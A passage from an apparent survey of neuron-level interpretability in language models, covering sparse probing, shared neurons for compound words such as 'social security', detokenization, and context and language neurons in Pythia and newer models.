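| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

The choice of method makes little difference, and for single neurons the mean difference works as well as any other method. L1 regularization does slightly better than the optimal method at k = 8. This is possible because the optimal method searches only 50 neurons, often runs out of time for larger k, and minimizes a loss on the training examples instead of maximizing F1 on new ones.

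Random neurons do surprisingly well. The procedure may explain some of this, since taking the best layer gives a random choice many chances to succeed. If the random neurons also came from the 1,024 that passed the filter, as the description of the experiments implies, they were already better than average. But their success also suggests that many neurons carry some information about any given feature, so a neuron can help a probe without representing the feature.

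### Good classifiers, good rankings and neurons that the model uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticized how researchers ranked neurons. They studied multilingual models related to BERT, an early transformer, and used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each word's representation. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the numerical results may not carry over to MLP neurons, but the criticisms apply to both.

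Antverg and Belinkov first criticize earlier studies for confusing the quality of a ranking with the quality of a classifier. Researchers had typically fitted a probe, used it to rank the coordinates, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top k coordinates. A good classifier can do well on this test even if the ranking is bad. Antverg and Belinkov therefore combined two classifiers with three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order, and tested them on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the cases, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. One of the classifiers was also better at memorizing which words had which label, which raised its accuracy on attributes such as part of speech.

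Gurnee and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they evaluate every selection with the same type of classifier. Optimal sparse probing can also prove that a low score is not due to a poor choice of neurons. However, the proof covers only the 50 neurons that passed the filter, and the filter can discard useful ones. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a feature and some unrelated noise, and a second neuron's activation is that noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first would isolate the feature, but the second neuron has a mean difference of zero, so it would not pass the filter. For larger k, the search also often stopped before proving anything. At k = 1, the problem is much less serious because researchers can test every neuron.

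The second criticism is that information in a model's activations may play no part in its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the coordinates. In most cases, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without changing the model's output. Shifting coordinates towards their average for another value of the attribute, for example from masculine to feminine, had more effect. In one test on Spanish, shifting 50 coordinates changed the gender of the predicted word but kept its dictionary form in 37% of cases, while setting the same 50 to zero never did. They had chosen these coordinates by mean difference, which usually gave less accurate probes than the other two rankings but was the most effective for changing the model's predictions.

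Selecting neurons better does not address this second criticism, because a probe only measures what the activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues accept that probing reveals little about causes. They also tested some neurons by ablation, which means fixing a neuron's activation, often at zero. Ablating single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on how well the model classified people. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have computed the fact, or that other neurons carry the same information. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments give another reason for caution, because a model can use information and still be unaffected when a value is set to zero.

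### What it means if three neurons do better than one

If a probe does poorly with one neuron but well with several, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features. Suppose the feature is "athlete" and the layer has separate neurons for five sports. A probe then needs all five to detect every athlete, even if each neuron is monosemantic.

Another possibility is composition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. Each neuron alone would be a poor detector of such players, but the three together would identify them. The example is plausible because the probes found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

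The scores can help identify a union. As an invented example, suppose that the five sports are equally common and that a quarter of soccer players are living women. For superposition, suppose that each of three neurons responds to the feature and to three unrelated, equally common features, and that only the feature activates all three neurons.

| What the layer represents | Precision and recall at k = 1 | F1 at k = 1 | Precision and recall at k = 3 | F1 at k = 3 |
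|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union (athletes) | 1 and 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Composition (living female soccer players) | 0.25 and 1 | 0.40 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Superposition | 0.25 and 1 | 0.40 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

In a union, a single neuron has high precision but misses most of the positives. An athlete, for example, usually activates only the neuron for one sport. Composition and superposition can produce identical scores, and in both cases the neurons fire together when the feature is present. To distinguish them, researchers have to check what else activates each neuron. In composition, a neuron for living people that helps identify soccer players also responds to other living people, whereas a neuron in superposition responds to unrelated things.

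A probe can succeed even if the model does not represent the feature. In Olah's example of a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, a probe could detect red perfectly by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red shapes. But the network has no feature for red, only for red triangles, red circles and so on.

A probe's score is also likely to rise somewhat whenever it uses more neurons. Between k = 1 and k = 3, the average score rose by 0.09 for random neurons and by 0.035 for neurons chosen by mean difference. A small rise for one feature is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents it.

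A probe can score perfectly at k = 1 even when several neurons carry the same information, because it needs only one of them. The score therefore doesn't show whether there are others. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and probing again to find the rest.

For other features, a few neurons are not enough. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe detected the model's response to unexpected text instead of falsehood itself. Probes for particular prefixes and suffixes also needed many neurons, perhaps because the token's representation already contains its spelling, so no neuron has to compute it.

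### Sparse probing since 2023

Researchers have since used sparse probing to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The strength of each direction is called a latent. If features are in superposition, latents might correspond to single features more often than neurons do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, chooses one, two or five latents by mean difference and measures how well a probe can detect a labelled concept from them.

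In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested on 113 datasets whether probes that use sparse autoencoder features do better than ordinary probes, which read the model's activations directly. They also tested conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe looked like the best choice for 14 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples.

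Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests on the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He calculated that, on the original *SAEBench* test with one latent and five datasets, the accuracy of two autoencoders must differ by at least 0.035 to reliably tell them apart from a single run of each. A version with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this threshold to 0.004 and was the most reliable test he compared, but it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same type of autoencoder.

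## Are compound words represented by shared neurons?

Compound words give some of the most direct evidence of shared neurons in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. Together, however, their activations identify "social security" almost perfectly. These neurons are in the early layers, where models join tokens into words and phrases.

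### From tokens to words and phrases

Tokens are often poor units of meaning. Social security is a system of benefits, which neither word conveys alone. Tokens that are only pieces of words can convey even less. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's language model Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the model has to combine them before it can use the word.

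Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a main function of neurons in early layers is detokenization, which means combining tokens into a representation of the word or phrase they form. According to Feucht and colleagues, that work found early neurons that fire on the last token of multi-token words, compound words, famous names and LaTeX commands. The model doesn't have the whole phrase until the last token, because attention in these models only carries information forward through the text. At "social", for example, the model has not yet received the word that distinguishes "social security" from "social media".

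Detokenization would give the model a second vocabulary of words and phrases, which could be enormous. A typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible bigrams. If only one in 10,000 were worth detecting, that would still be 250,000. Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, has only 131,072 neurons, 8,192 in each of its 16 layers.

N-grams are also binary and mutually exclusive, so in toy models they can share neurons with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues add that n-grams are simple to detect. A neuron can detect "social security" from just the current token and the previous one, so there can be a wide gap between its weakest activation on the phrase and its strongest activation on anything similar. By contrast, evidence that a text is French builds up gradually, so a model may represent "French" as a matter of degree.

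### The test on 21 compounds

To choose the compounds, Gurnee and colleagues began with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetical tokens in the test portion of the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train the Pythia models. They kept a pair only if the probability of each word given the other was below 0.3, so that both words often occurred apart. From the remaining pairs, they selected by hand 21 that meant something quite different from their separate words, including "prime factors", "blood pressure", "credit card", "living room" and "side effects". A few of the 21, such as "human rights" and "federal government", nevertheless mean roughly what their words suggest.

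The plan was to collect 10,000 sequences of 24 tokens for each compound. For "social security", 2,000 would end in the full phrase, 4,000 in "social" followed by a different word, and 4,000 in "security" preceded by a different word. The finished dataset has 167,959 sequences, about 8,000 per compound, so some compounds must have had fewer examples than planned. The probes used the neurons' activations at the last token.

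Because of these negative examples, a neuron has to respond to the combination of the two words to score well. A neuron that fired on every "security" would find all 2,000 positives but also fire on 4,000 negatives, for a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that fired on every token after "social" would score the same.

The search has to start at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the MLP neurons in layer 0 receive only the current token and cannot detect a bigram.

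For each compound, the probes found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the negative examples. Taken alone, this result suggests that "social security" and the other compounds each have several dedicated neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues then recorded what else activated these neurons in a much larger body of text, and found many different words and phrases. Their main example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. It fires on "prime factors", on "International Coven" (the beginning of "International Covenant"), and on many other fragments with no apparent connection. Any of these could have caused the signal that later layers receive when the neuron fires.

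The neuron's strongest activations are misleading. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who looked only at these 20 examples might call it a neuron for German words about beauty, with no reason to suspect that it also responds to a term from arithmetic.

The probes did not just happen to pick unusual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also show unrelated n-grams that activate neuron 0 of layer 1 in each of the seven Pythia models. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so this choice is almost random, although seven neurons are a small sample.

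All the compound-word neurons also had higher recall than precision, as expected if they respond to other things as well as the compound. This is weaker evidence than the examples from ordinary text, because the class weighting also favoured recall.

### How three shared neurons can identify "social security"

For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues picked out three neurons in the same layer. Each was clearly more active on the phrase than on pairs that contained only one of its words. But each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly than to "social security", so no threshold on any one of them could isolate the phrase. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens they observed. They found similar examples for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B. They believe "social security" was the first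 example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

An idealized version shows why adding helps. Suppose neurons A, B and C all detect "social security", but A also detects "prime factors", B "blood pressure" and C "credit card". Each neuron has an input weight of 1 for each word of its two phrases, in the right position, and a bias of −1.

| Last two words | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
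|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A's activation does not distinguish "social security" from "prime factors". Neuron A also fires on "social factors", because it only adds up contributions from individual words. The other two neurons do not respond to "prime factors" or "social factors", so the three activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else in the table. A later layer can subtract 2 and apply its activation function to get 1 for "social security" and 0 otherwise. Even if "prime factors" activated neuron A twice as strongly as "social security" does, the sum would be only 2 and the output would still be 0.

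Requiring several neurons to fire together can raise F1 substantially in ordinary text. The neuron from the earlier example, which detects 95% of a phrase's occurrences but fires on 0.1% of all other tokens, has an F1 of only about 0.02 for a phrase that occurs once per 100,000 tokens. If a probe requires three such neurons to fire together, and their errors are independent, it detects 86% of the occurrences (0.95³) but fires on only one in a billion other tokens. In 100 million tokens, it finds 857 of the 1,000 occurrences with an average of 0.1 false positives, so its F1 is 0.92. Real neurons would gain less because their errors overlap. For example, all three might respond weakly to "security" in general.

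Such a code also has room for many phrases. If no two phrases may share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can belong to only one phrase. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 34 million pairs, and each set of three neurons uses three of them, so there is room for about 11 million phrases, compared with 8,192 if each phrase has its own neuron. A real layer must represent far fewer than 11 million, because at that limit every neuron would respond to about 4,000 phrases and to a huge number of mixtures of their words.

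### Checking the neuron axes and the number of neurons

Features that lie at an angle to the neuron axes would also make neurons polysemantic, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these axes have a special role in representing compounds. They multiplied the activations in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B by a matrix of random numbers, so that each new axis was a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. (This also stretches the space, so it is not strictly a rotation.) They then trained one-variable probes on the 100 original neurons and the 100 new axes with the largest mean difference, and compared the F1 scores of the best 50 from each set. They averaged the results over five random matrices.

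Single neurons predicted the compounds better than random axes did. The two should have done about equally well if the information about a compound had no particular relation to the neurons. But the result would look similar if each compound had a few dedicated neurons, so the examples from ordinary text are needed to show that the neurons are shared.

Usually one to five neurons scored notably higher than the rest, but all of the top 50 scored high. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in their absolute-value networks, where one main neuron often handled a feature and several others contributed a little.

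Correct classification may require far fewer neurons than the model uses. If the weakest activation on "social security" is only just above the strongest activation on anything else, a threshold can still separate them, but later layers would receive a noisy signal. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the probes' logistic loss, which is lower when a probe is both correct and confident. As they increased k, the loss first fell along a power law, so each doubling of k reduced it by roughly the same proportion. Then the curve bent sharply, and adding neurons no longer reduced the loss. Here too, probes on neurons generally had a lower loss than probes on random axes.

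Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the bend may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound. This is speculative, because the probe itself could also produce a bend. With only a few thousand training examples, a probe may be unable to estimate more than a certain number of weights well enough for them to help.

Gurnee and colleagues also point out that their task was easy. The probes only had to distinguish a compound from pairs that shared one of its words, whereas the model has to distinguish it from every other n-gram. Context could also help. For example, "blood pressure" occurs mostly in medical text, so a direction that loosely tracks medical vocabulary could predict it with some success. They expect that such clues helped the random axes and that the comparison therefore understates how closely the compounds align with neurons.

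### From shared neurons to superposition

The experiments directly support the conclusions that, in early layers, many neurons respond to unrelated n-grams and sums of a few such neurons identify a compound much better than any one of them does. They cannot show that the features outnumber the neurons, as superposition requires, because 8,192 neurons are more than enough to give each of the 21 compounds its own neuron.

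To close the gap, Gurnee and colleagues argue that training should align features with neurons if there are enough neurons, and that there are far more useful n-grams, names and facts than neurons. The first claim is weaker, because an incentive to align features does not guarantee alignment.

Later research makes the second step more concrete. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens. They compared the model's internal states for these words with its states for nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens. A simple classifier reading the residual stream at the last token could tell real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy in the best layer. At the token before the last, it reached only 61%, so the model seems to recognize the complete word and not just a familiar sequence of tokens. The sample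 alone is larger than the number of neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B, and it contains no compounds or names. These results still don't establish how many words a single layer represents, because the model could divide the words among several layers, and the classifier shows only that the model distinguishes words from nonsense.

Feucht and colleagues tried to extract a list of all the words and phrases that a model treats as units, which would allow a proper count. They trained probes to recover nearby tokens from the residual streams of two Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the residual stream rapidly loses information about the tokens that make up the word or name, including the last one. Other tokens do not show this loss. It probably occurs because early layers replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

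They then used the loss as a sign that a sequence forms a unit. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, 45% of them multi-token words or names. But it found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, and it did even worse with Llama 3. The list is too incomplete to support a comparison with the number of neurons.

### The roles of attention and MLP layers

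Later experiments indicate that attention brings the earlier tokens to the last position and that MLP layers then combine them.

Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attended much more to the first token than an ordinary word did to the word before it. Attention to the first token then fell by up to 90%. A few layers later, the MLP outputs began to resemble the complete word, before the residual stream did.

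To test whether these outputs matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for the complete word in the residual stream at "ing". They found it for 85% of the words. MLP outputs resembled the complete word in only about 5% of the layers, but removing those outputs lowered the figure to 18%. Removing the same number of other MLP outputs made little difference.

They did the same with country names, splitting each in two before asking the model for the capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the ones that resembled the country's name. The MLP layers therefore supply something the model needs for its answers.

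In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two contributions more precisely. They split words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token and measured how closely the model's internal state at the last piece matched its state for the intact word. For example, the model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to observe the effect.

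Both "po-or" and "err-or" end in the same piece, so any difference between them at that position must come from the earlier piece, through attention. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of layer 1 from a successful split into a failed one, the internal state moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that begin with the same piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the attention output moved the state only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output of the same layer moved it 53%. Attention thus supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with information about the current one.

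Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, although the number of layers varied. Models that use rotary position encoding, as Pythia does, needed one to five layers, which fits with the compound-word neurons in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B. Busigin and Pinter also mention a 2025 study by Kamoda and colleagues, who found structure in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer that supports detokenization.

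These results may not carry over fully to compounds. Busigin and Pinter needed to compare each split word with its single-token form, and "social security" has no such form. They also found that attention in layer 1 had about one-eighth as much effect on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" as on split words. Nobody has tested whether compounds behave more like split words or like ordinary pairs.

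The experiments also treat each MLP layer as a whole. They show that MLP layers take part in detokenization, but the results would have been the same if every word had its own neuron.

### Do single neurons join the tokens?

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) did examine the individual neurons in *Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts on how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Names resemble compounds because "Michael Jordan" means something that neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" does alone. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then identify the sport, with 86% accuracy on a selected set of names.

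The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of the simplest explanation, and all three failed. Under that explanation, many neurons each perform a logical AND on the two names, independently of one another, and directly add what the model knows about the person.

The MLP layers should not depend on one another, but blocking the connections between them by substituting average values significantly reduced performance, especially for connections that started at layer 2.

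If these neurons detect a person's name, the same ones should also matter for every fact about that person. The team took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated each neuron in turn. The neurons that mattered were mostly different for each fact. Their effects were moderately correlated for only two facts, the year Jordan entered the professional league and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

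The third prediction was that each neuron's own activation function performs the AND. To test this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate parts would suggest:

excess = E(both) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

Here E is the neuron's average activation in each case. The excess is 0 if the neuron adds its responses to the two names. For a perfect AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Among the neurons that directly influenced the answer, the activation function typically accounted for only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so much of the combining happened in earlier layers.

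An example with four names shows why several steps might help. If a neuron adds its inputs for first and last names, its total input for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan equals its total for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. So if the inputs for both basketball players exceed its threshold, the input for at least one of the mixed names must too. The same problem made neuron A fire on "social factors". Earlier layers can reduce it by giving each full name a representation that is no longer the sum of its parts. The team found partial evidence of this in the outputs of most of the MLP layers, which were 60% to 70% of the way from a pure sum to having no such structure.

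The results for athletes are therefore evidence against the idea that single neurons in one layer do all the computation. They are weaker evidence against it for the compound-word neurons in layer 1 of Pythia. The only earlier MLP layer has no access to the previous word, so these neurons have to combine the two words themselves, apart from what attention contributes.

Although this process is spread out, the Google DeepMind team found one neuron with a recognizable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active on a baseball player than on another athlete in 89% of comparisons. When they fixed it at its average activation, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. It also fired on baseball-related text in news articles, but on Wikipedia it responded to the word "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team concluded that it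 was probably polysemantic. One reader objected that "goal" might be related to the neuron's role, since American football has no goalkeepers and the neuron also seemed to count against American football.

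## Do important context features get their own neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers of the Pythia models, that fire almost only on French text, Go code or US patents. They call these context neurons because each is active throughout one kind of text. These neurons are the study's best candidates for the dedicated neurons that toy models predicted for important features.

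### Why context features seemed likely to get neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to be important enough to get their own neurons, because recognizing that a text is in French, for example, helps a model predict almost every token in the rest of the text.

They also expected these features to be hard to represent with shared neurons, because the evidence for them builds up gradually and weak evidence looks the same as interference. After "restaurant", which is also an English word, a neuron for French might be only slightly active. If an unrelated phrase activates it just as weakly, later layers cannot distinguish the two cases.

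The argument has gaps. Gurnee and colleagues note that even a frequent and important feature probably has rare features that seldom occur with it, and these could share its neuron with little interference. The evidence from toy models for dedicated neurons also came from features that vary in strength, whereas a text is usually either in French or not.

### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 27 context features: nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text. For natural languages, they used 28,084 passages from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. They took a random stretch of each document, partly so that the opening lines would not reveal the speaker's country. For programming languages, they used 5,397 source files from GitHub whose language a classifier had identified with over 90% confidence. For sources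 of text, they used 8,413 passages from nine parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia, Enron emails and US patent office documents.

The probes use activations averaged over each passage, so a neuron for something narrower, such as French nouns, could look like a neuron for French. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the activations on every token. They show three neurons in detail, for French, Go and patents, and 21 more examples. All fire on most tokens in their own context and on few tokens elsewhere.

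The Go neuron, number 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, illustrates what a context neuron might do. Many programming languages use the same token, "return", to end a function and pass back a result, but the neuron fires on it only in Go code. This helps with prediction because what follows "return" differs between languages. Go functions, for example, often return a result together with an error, as in "return nil, err". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context neurons disambiguate tokens in this way.

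The datasets limit how we can interpret the labels. The Europarl passages are all similar in style and topic, so a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would score as well as one that responds to all French. Source files contain English comments and licence notices, and probes did worst on HTML and XML, which often contain a lot of ordinary text.

### How much the model depends on one neuron

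Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the context neurons by setting their activations to 0 on every token. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

These two figures are probably for different features. The language neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show come from the smallest model, while the neurons they show from the largest model detect sources of text, so the 0.2% most likely refers to patents. Some of the difference may therefore come from the feature rather than the size of the model.

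Even for a single feature, an ablation measures how much the model's performance depends on the neuron, which can be much less than the feature's importance. Suppose recognizing French lowers the loss by 0.5 per token, and two neurons each signal French. If later layers can use either signal, ablating one neuron leaves the loss unchanged, but ablating both raises it by 0.5. The largest Pythia model has over forty times as many neurons as the smallest, so it has far more room for this redundancy.

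A large effect is therefore good evidence that a feature is important, but a feature can be important even if the effect is small. The 8% also measures importance per occurrence, regardless of how common French is. If 1% of all tokens were in French texts, and the loss on them were about average, the neuron would lower the loss over all text by roughly 0.08%. Gurnee and colleagues report no ablations of the compound-word neurons, so we can't compare the importance of French and "social security" on the same scale.

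Setting neurons to 0 can also hide an effect. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes attempts to switch off languages in newer models by changing sets of neurons. A value of 0 was not enough in Llama-3.1-8B, which needed −1, or in Mistral-Nemo, which needed −2.5. A neuron at 0 adds nothing to the residual stream, while a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

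### A German neuron during training

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies how a context neuron forms in the smallest Pythia model. EleutherAI saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Quirke and colleagues trained one-neuron probes at successive checkpoints to distinguish German from English passages in Europarl.

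At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Most did so around checkpoint 10, when the model's predictions were improving rapidly in both languages, and most no longer met that threshold by checkpoint 15. Neuron 669 in layer 3 kept improving and reached 0.97 at checkpoint 30. Some of the 229 may not have been German neurons, because the probes compared only two languages. A neuron that responded only to English, or to every language except English, would also have met the threshold.

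To measure how much the model used neuron 669, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its average on English text. At checkpoint 20, this raised the loss on German by just 0.4%, even though the neuron had reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10%, similar to the effect of the French neuron in the same model. Most of the other 228 neurons had no noticeable effect at any stage.

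The German neuron's output weights directly raise the probability of common German tokens and leave that of common English tokens almost unchanged. The neuron also affects predictions indirectly, by enabling neurons in later layers to recognize and continue German trigrams (sequences of three tokens). These neurons respond to a trigram only if the German neuron is active, and Quirke and colleagues call the combination a contextual n-gram. For 189 trigrams, ablating the German neuron in the trained model more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams because the German neuron strongly affected them, so the effect on a typical trigram is probably smaller.

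The model had learned to predict these trigrams by about checkpoint 10, without using the German neuron. It came to depend on the neuron only later, and its predictions hardly improved. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this dependence reduces interference. Neurons that detect n-grams probably respond to several of them, and requiring a signal for German would stop them from firing by mistake on other text. If they are right, a dedicated neuron for a common feature helps the model share neurons among rare features.

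The neuron could identify German well before the model relied on its output. This complicates the importance prediction, because the neuron's importance to the finished model cannot explain why it first appeared. German itself may have been important from the start, with many neurons carrying the information, but Quirke and colleagues would not have detected this because they ablated the neurons one at a time. They also caution that the sudden appearance of so many German neurons may be partly due to the training schedule, which gradually increased the size of the weight updates early in training.

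### Language neurons in newer models

Studies of newer models usually look for sets of language neurons instead of the single best neuron. Many use LAPE, a method Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It estimates how often each neuron is active in each language, computes the entropy of these frequencies, which measures how evenly they are spread, and selects neurons with low entropy. A neuron active only in French has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in all languages has the highest possible entropy.

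Neurons selected this way may matter little. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared LAPE with its own method, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the model's output. Le and Li set the selected neurons in Llama 2 to 0 and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The table lists the share of correct answers with the neurons selected for Vietnamese set to 0.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
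|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Selected by LAPE | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 |
| Selected by CRANE | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |

Removing the LAPE neurons slightly improved the Vietnamese score. Removing the CRANE neurons reduced it by 40%, which left the model no better than guessing (about 0.25 on four-option questions). It also reduced the English score by 23% and the Chinese score by 19%, so these neurons matter for Vietnamese but are not dedicated to it. The results for Chinese were weaker. Removing the neurons CRANE selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score by 0.016 and the Vietnamese score by 0.038.

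Multiple-choice scores can also miss effects that the loss would show, since a model can become less certain and still choose the same answer. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured perplexity, which rises with the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, setting groups of language and culture neurons to 0 raised the perplexity, while doing the same to random neurons had a negligible effect. This supports the results of the Pythia ablations, though it tested groups of neurons rather than individual ones.

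Some evidence also suggests that larger models depend less on individual neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying language neurons raised perplexity more in smaller models, and suggests that fewer neurons may carry the language in those models. We might also expect redundancy because information about the language is present throughout a model. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French and averaged the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Later layers might therefore recover the language even without a particular neuron, although the experiment did not remove any neurons.

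Other neurons respond to several languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should identify these separately from neurons for a single language. Martins and Dunn cite Tang and colleagues' finding that about 25% of the neurons active in Japanese tasks were also active in Chinese ones. Toy models gave conflicting predictions for languages, because languages are important, which favors dedicated neurons, but rarely occur together, which favors shared ones. Newer models seem to contain both kinds. Shared neurons do not necessarily involve superposition, because a neuron that responds to both Chinese and Japanese may represent something the languages have in common, such as shared characters.

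*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 and found language-specific neurons for most of the programming languages, but not for Java or C#, which closely resemble other languages. Both are widely used, so being common in the training text does not guarantee a dedicated neuron. Whether Java gets one may depend on how much better the model predicts code when it distinguishes Java from similar languages.

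### Facts about people and false statements

Unlike the French neuron, the neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, had hardly any effect when ablated one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues took the names from the online database Wikidata and used each name at most three times per dataset, so that the probes would not rely on a few famous people.

The contrast with the French neuron is weaker than it seems, because the tests differed. The French test measured the loss on every token of a text. The test for facts about people gave the model a few solved examples and then checked its classifications, which may stay the same even if the probabilities change. The factual neurons shown as examples also come from the largest model, where ablating even a context neuron had little effect. The null result therefore does not show that these facts are unimportant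 to the model.

The search for a falsehood neuron failed at an earlier stage, because no small set of neurons detected false statements well. This would count against the importance prediction only if recognizing falsehood lowered the loss substantially. A language model learns to predict both true and false sentences, and nobody has measured how much telling them apart would lower its loss.

### Why it is hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic

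Gurnee and colleagues believe that their context neurons are monosemantic but say that this is extremely difficult to prove, partly because it is hard to decide what the feature is. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text and on other tokens associated with France. We could call these errors or say that the neuron represents a broader feature that includes both the language and the country. Similarly, many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, which are part of a source file but usually in English.

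In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested what language neurons detect in newer models. They wrote Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and used LAPE to find the associated neurons again. In Llama 3.2 1B, of all the neurons found for one or both versions of a language, typically less than 30% were shared. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the sets much less. These results suggest that the neurons respond mainly to spelling and vocabulary. The French neuron cannot simply detect the Latin alphabet, because most of the Europarl languages use it, but it might only add up evidence from typically French words.

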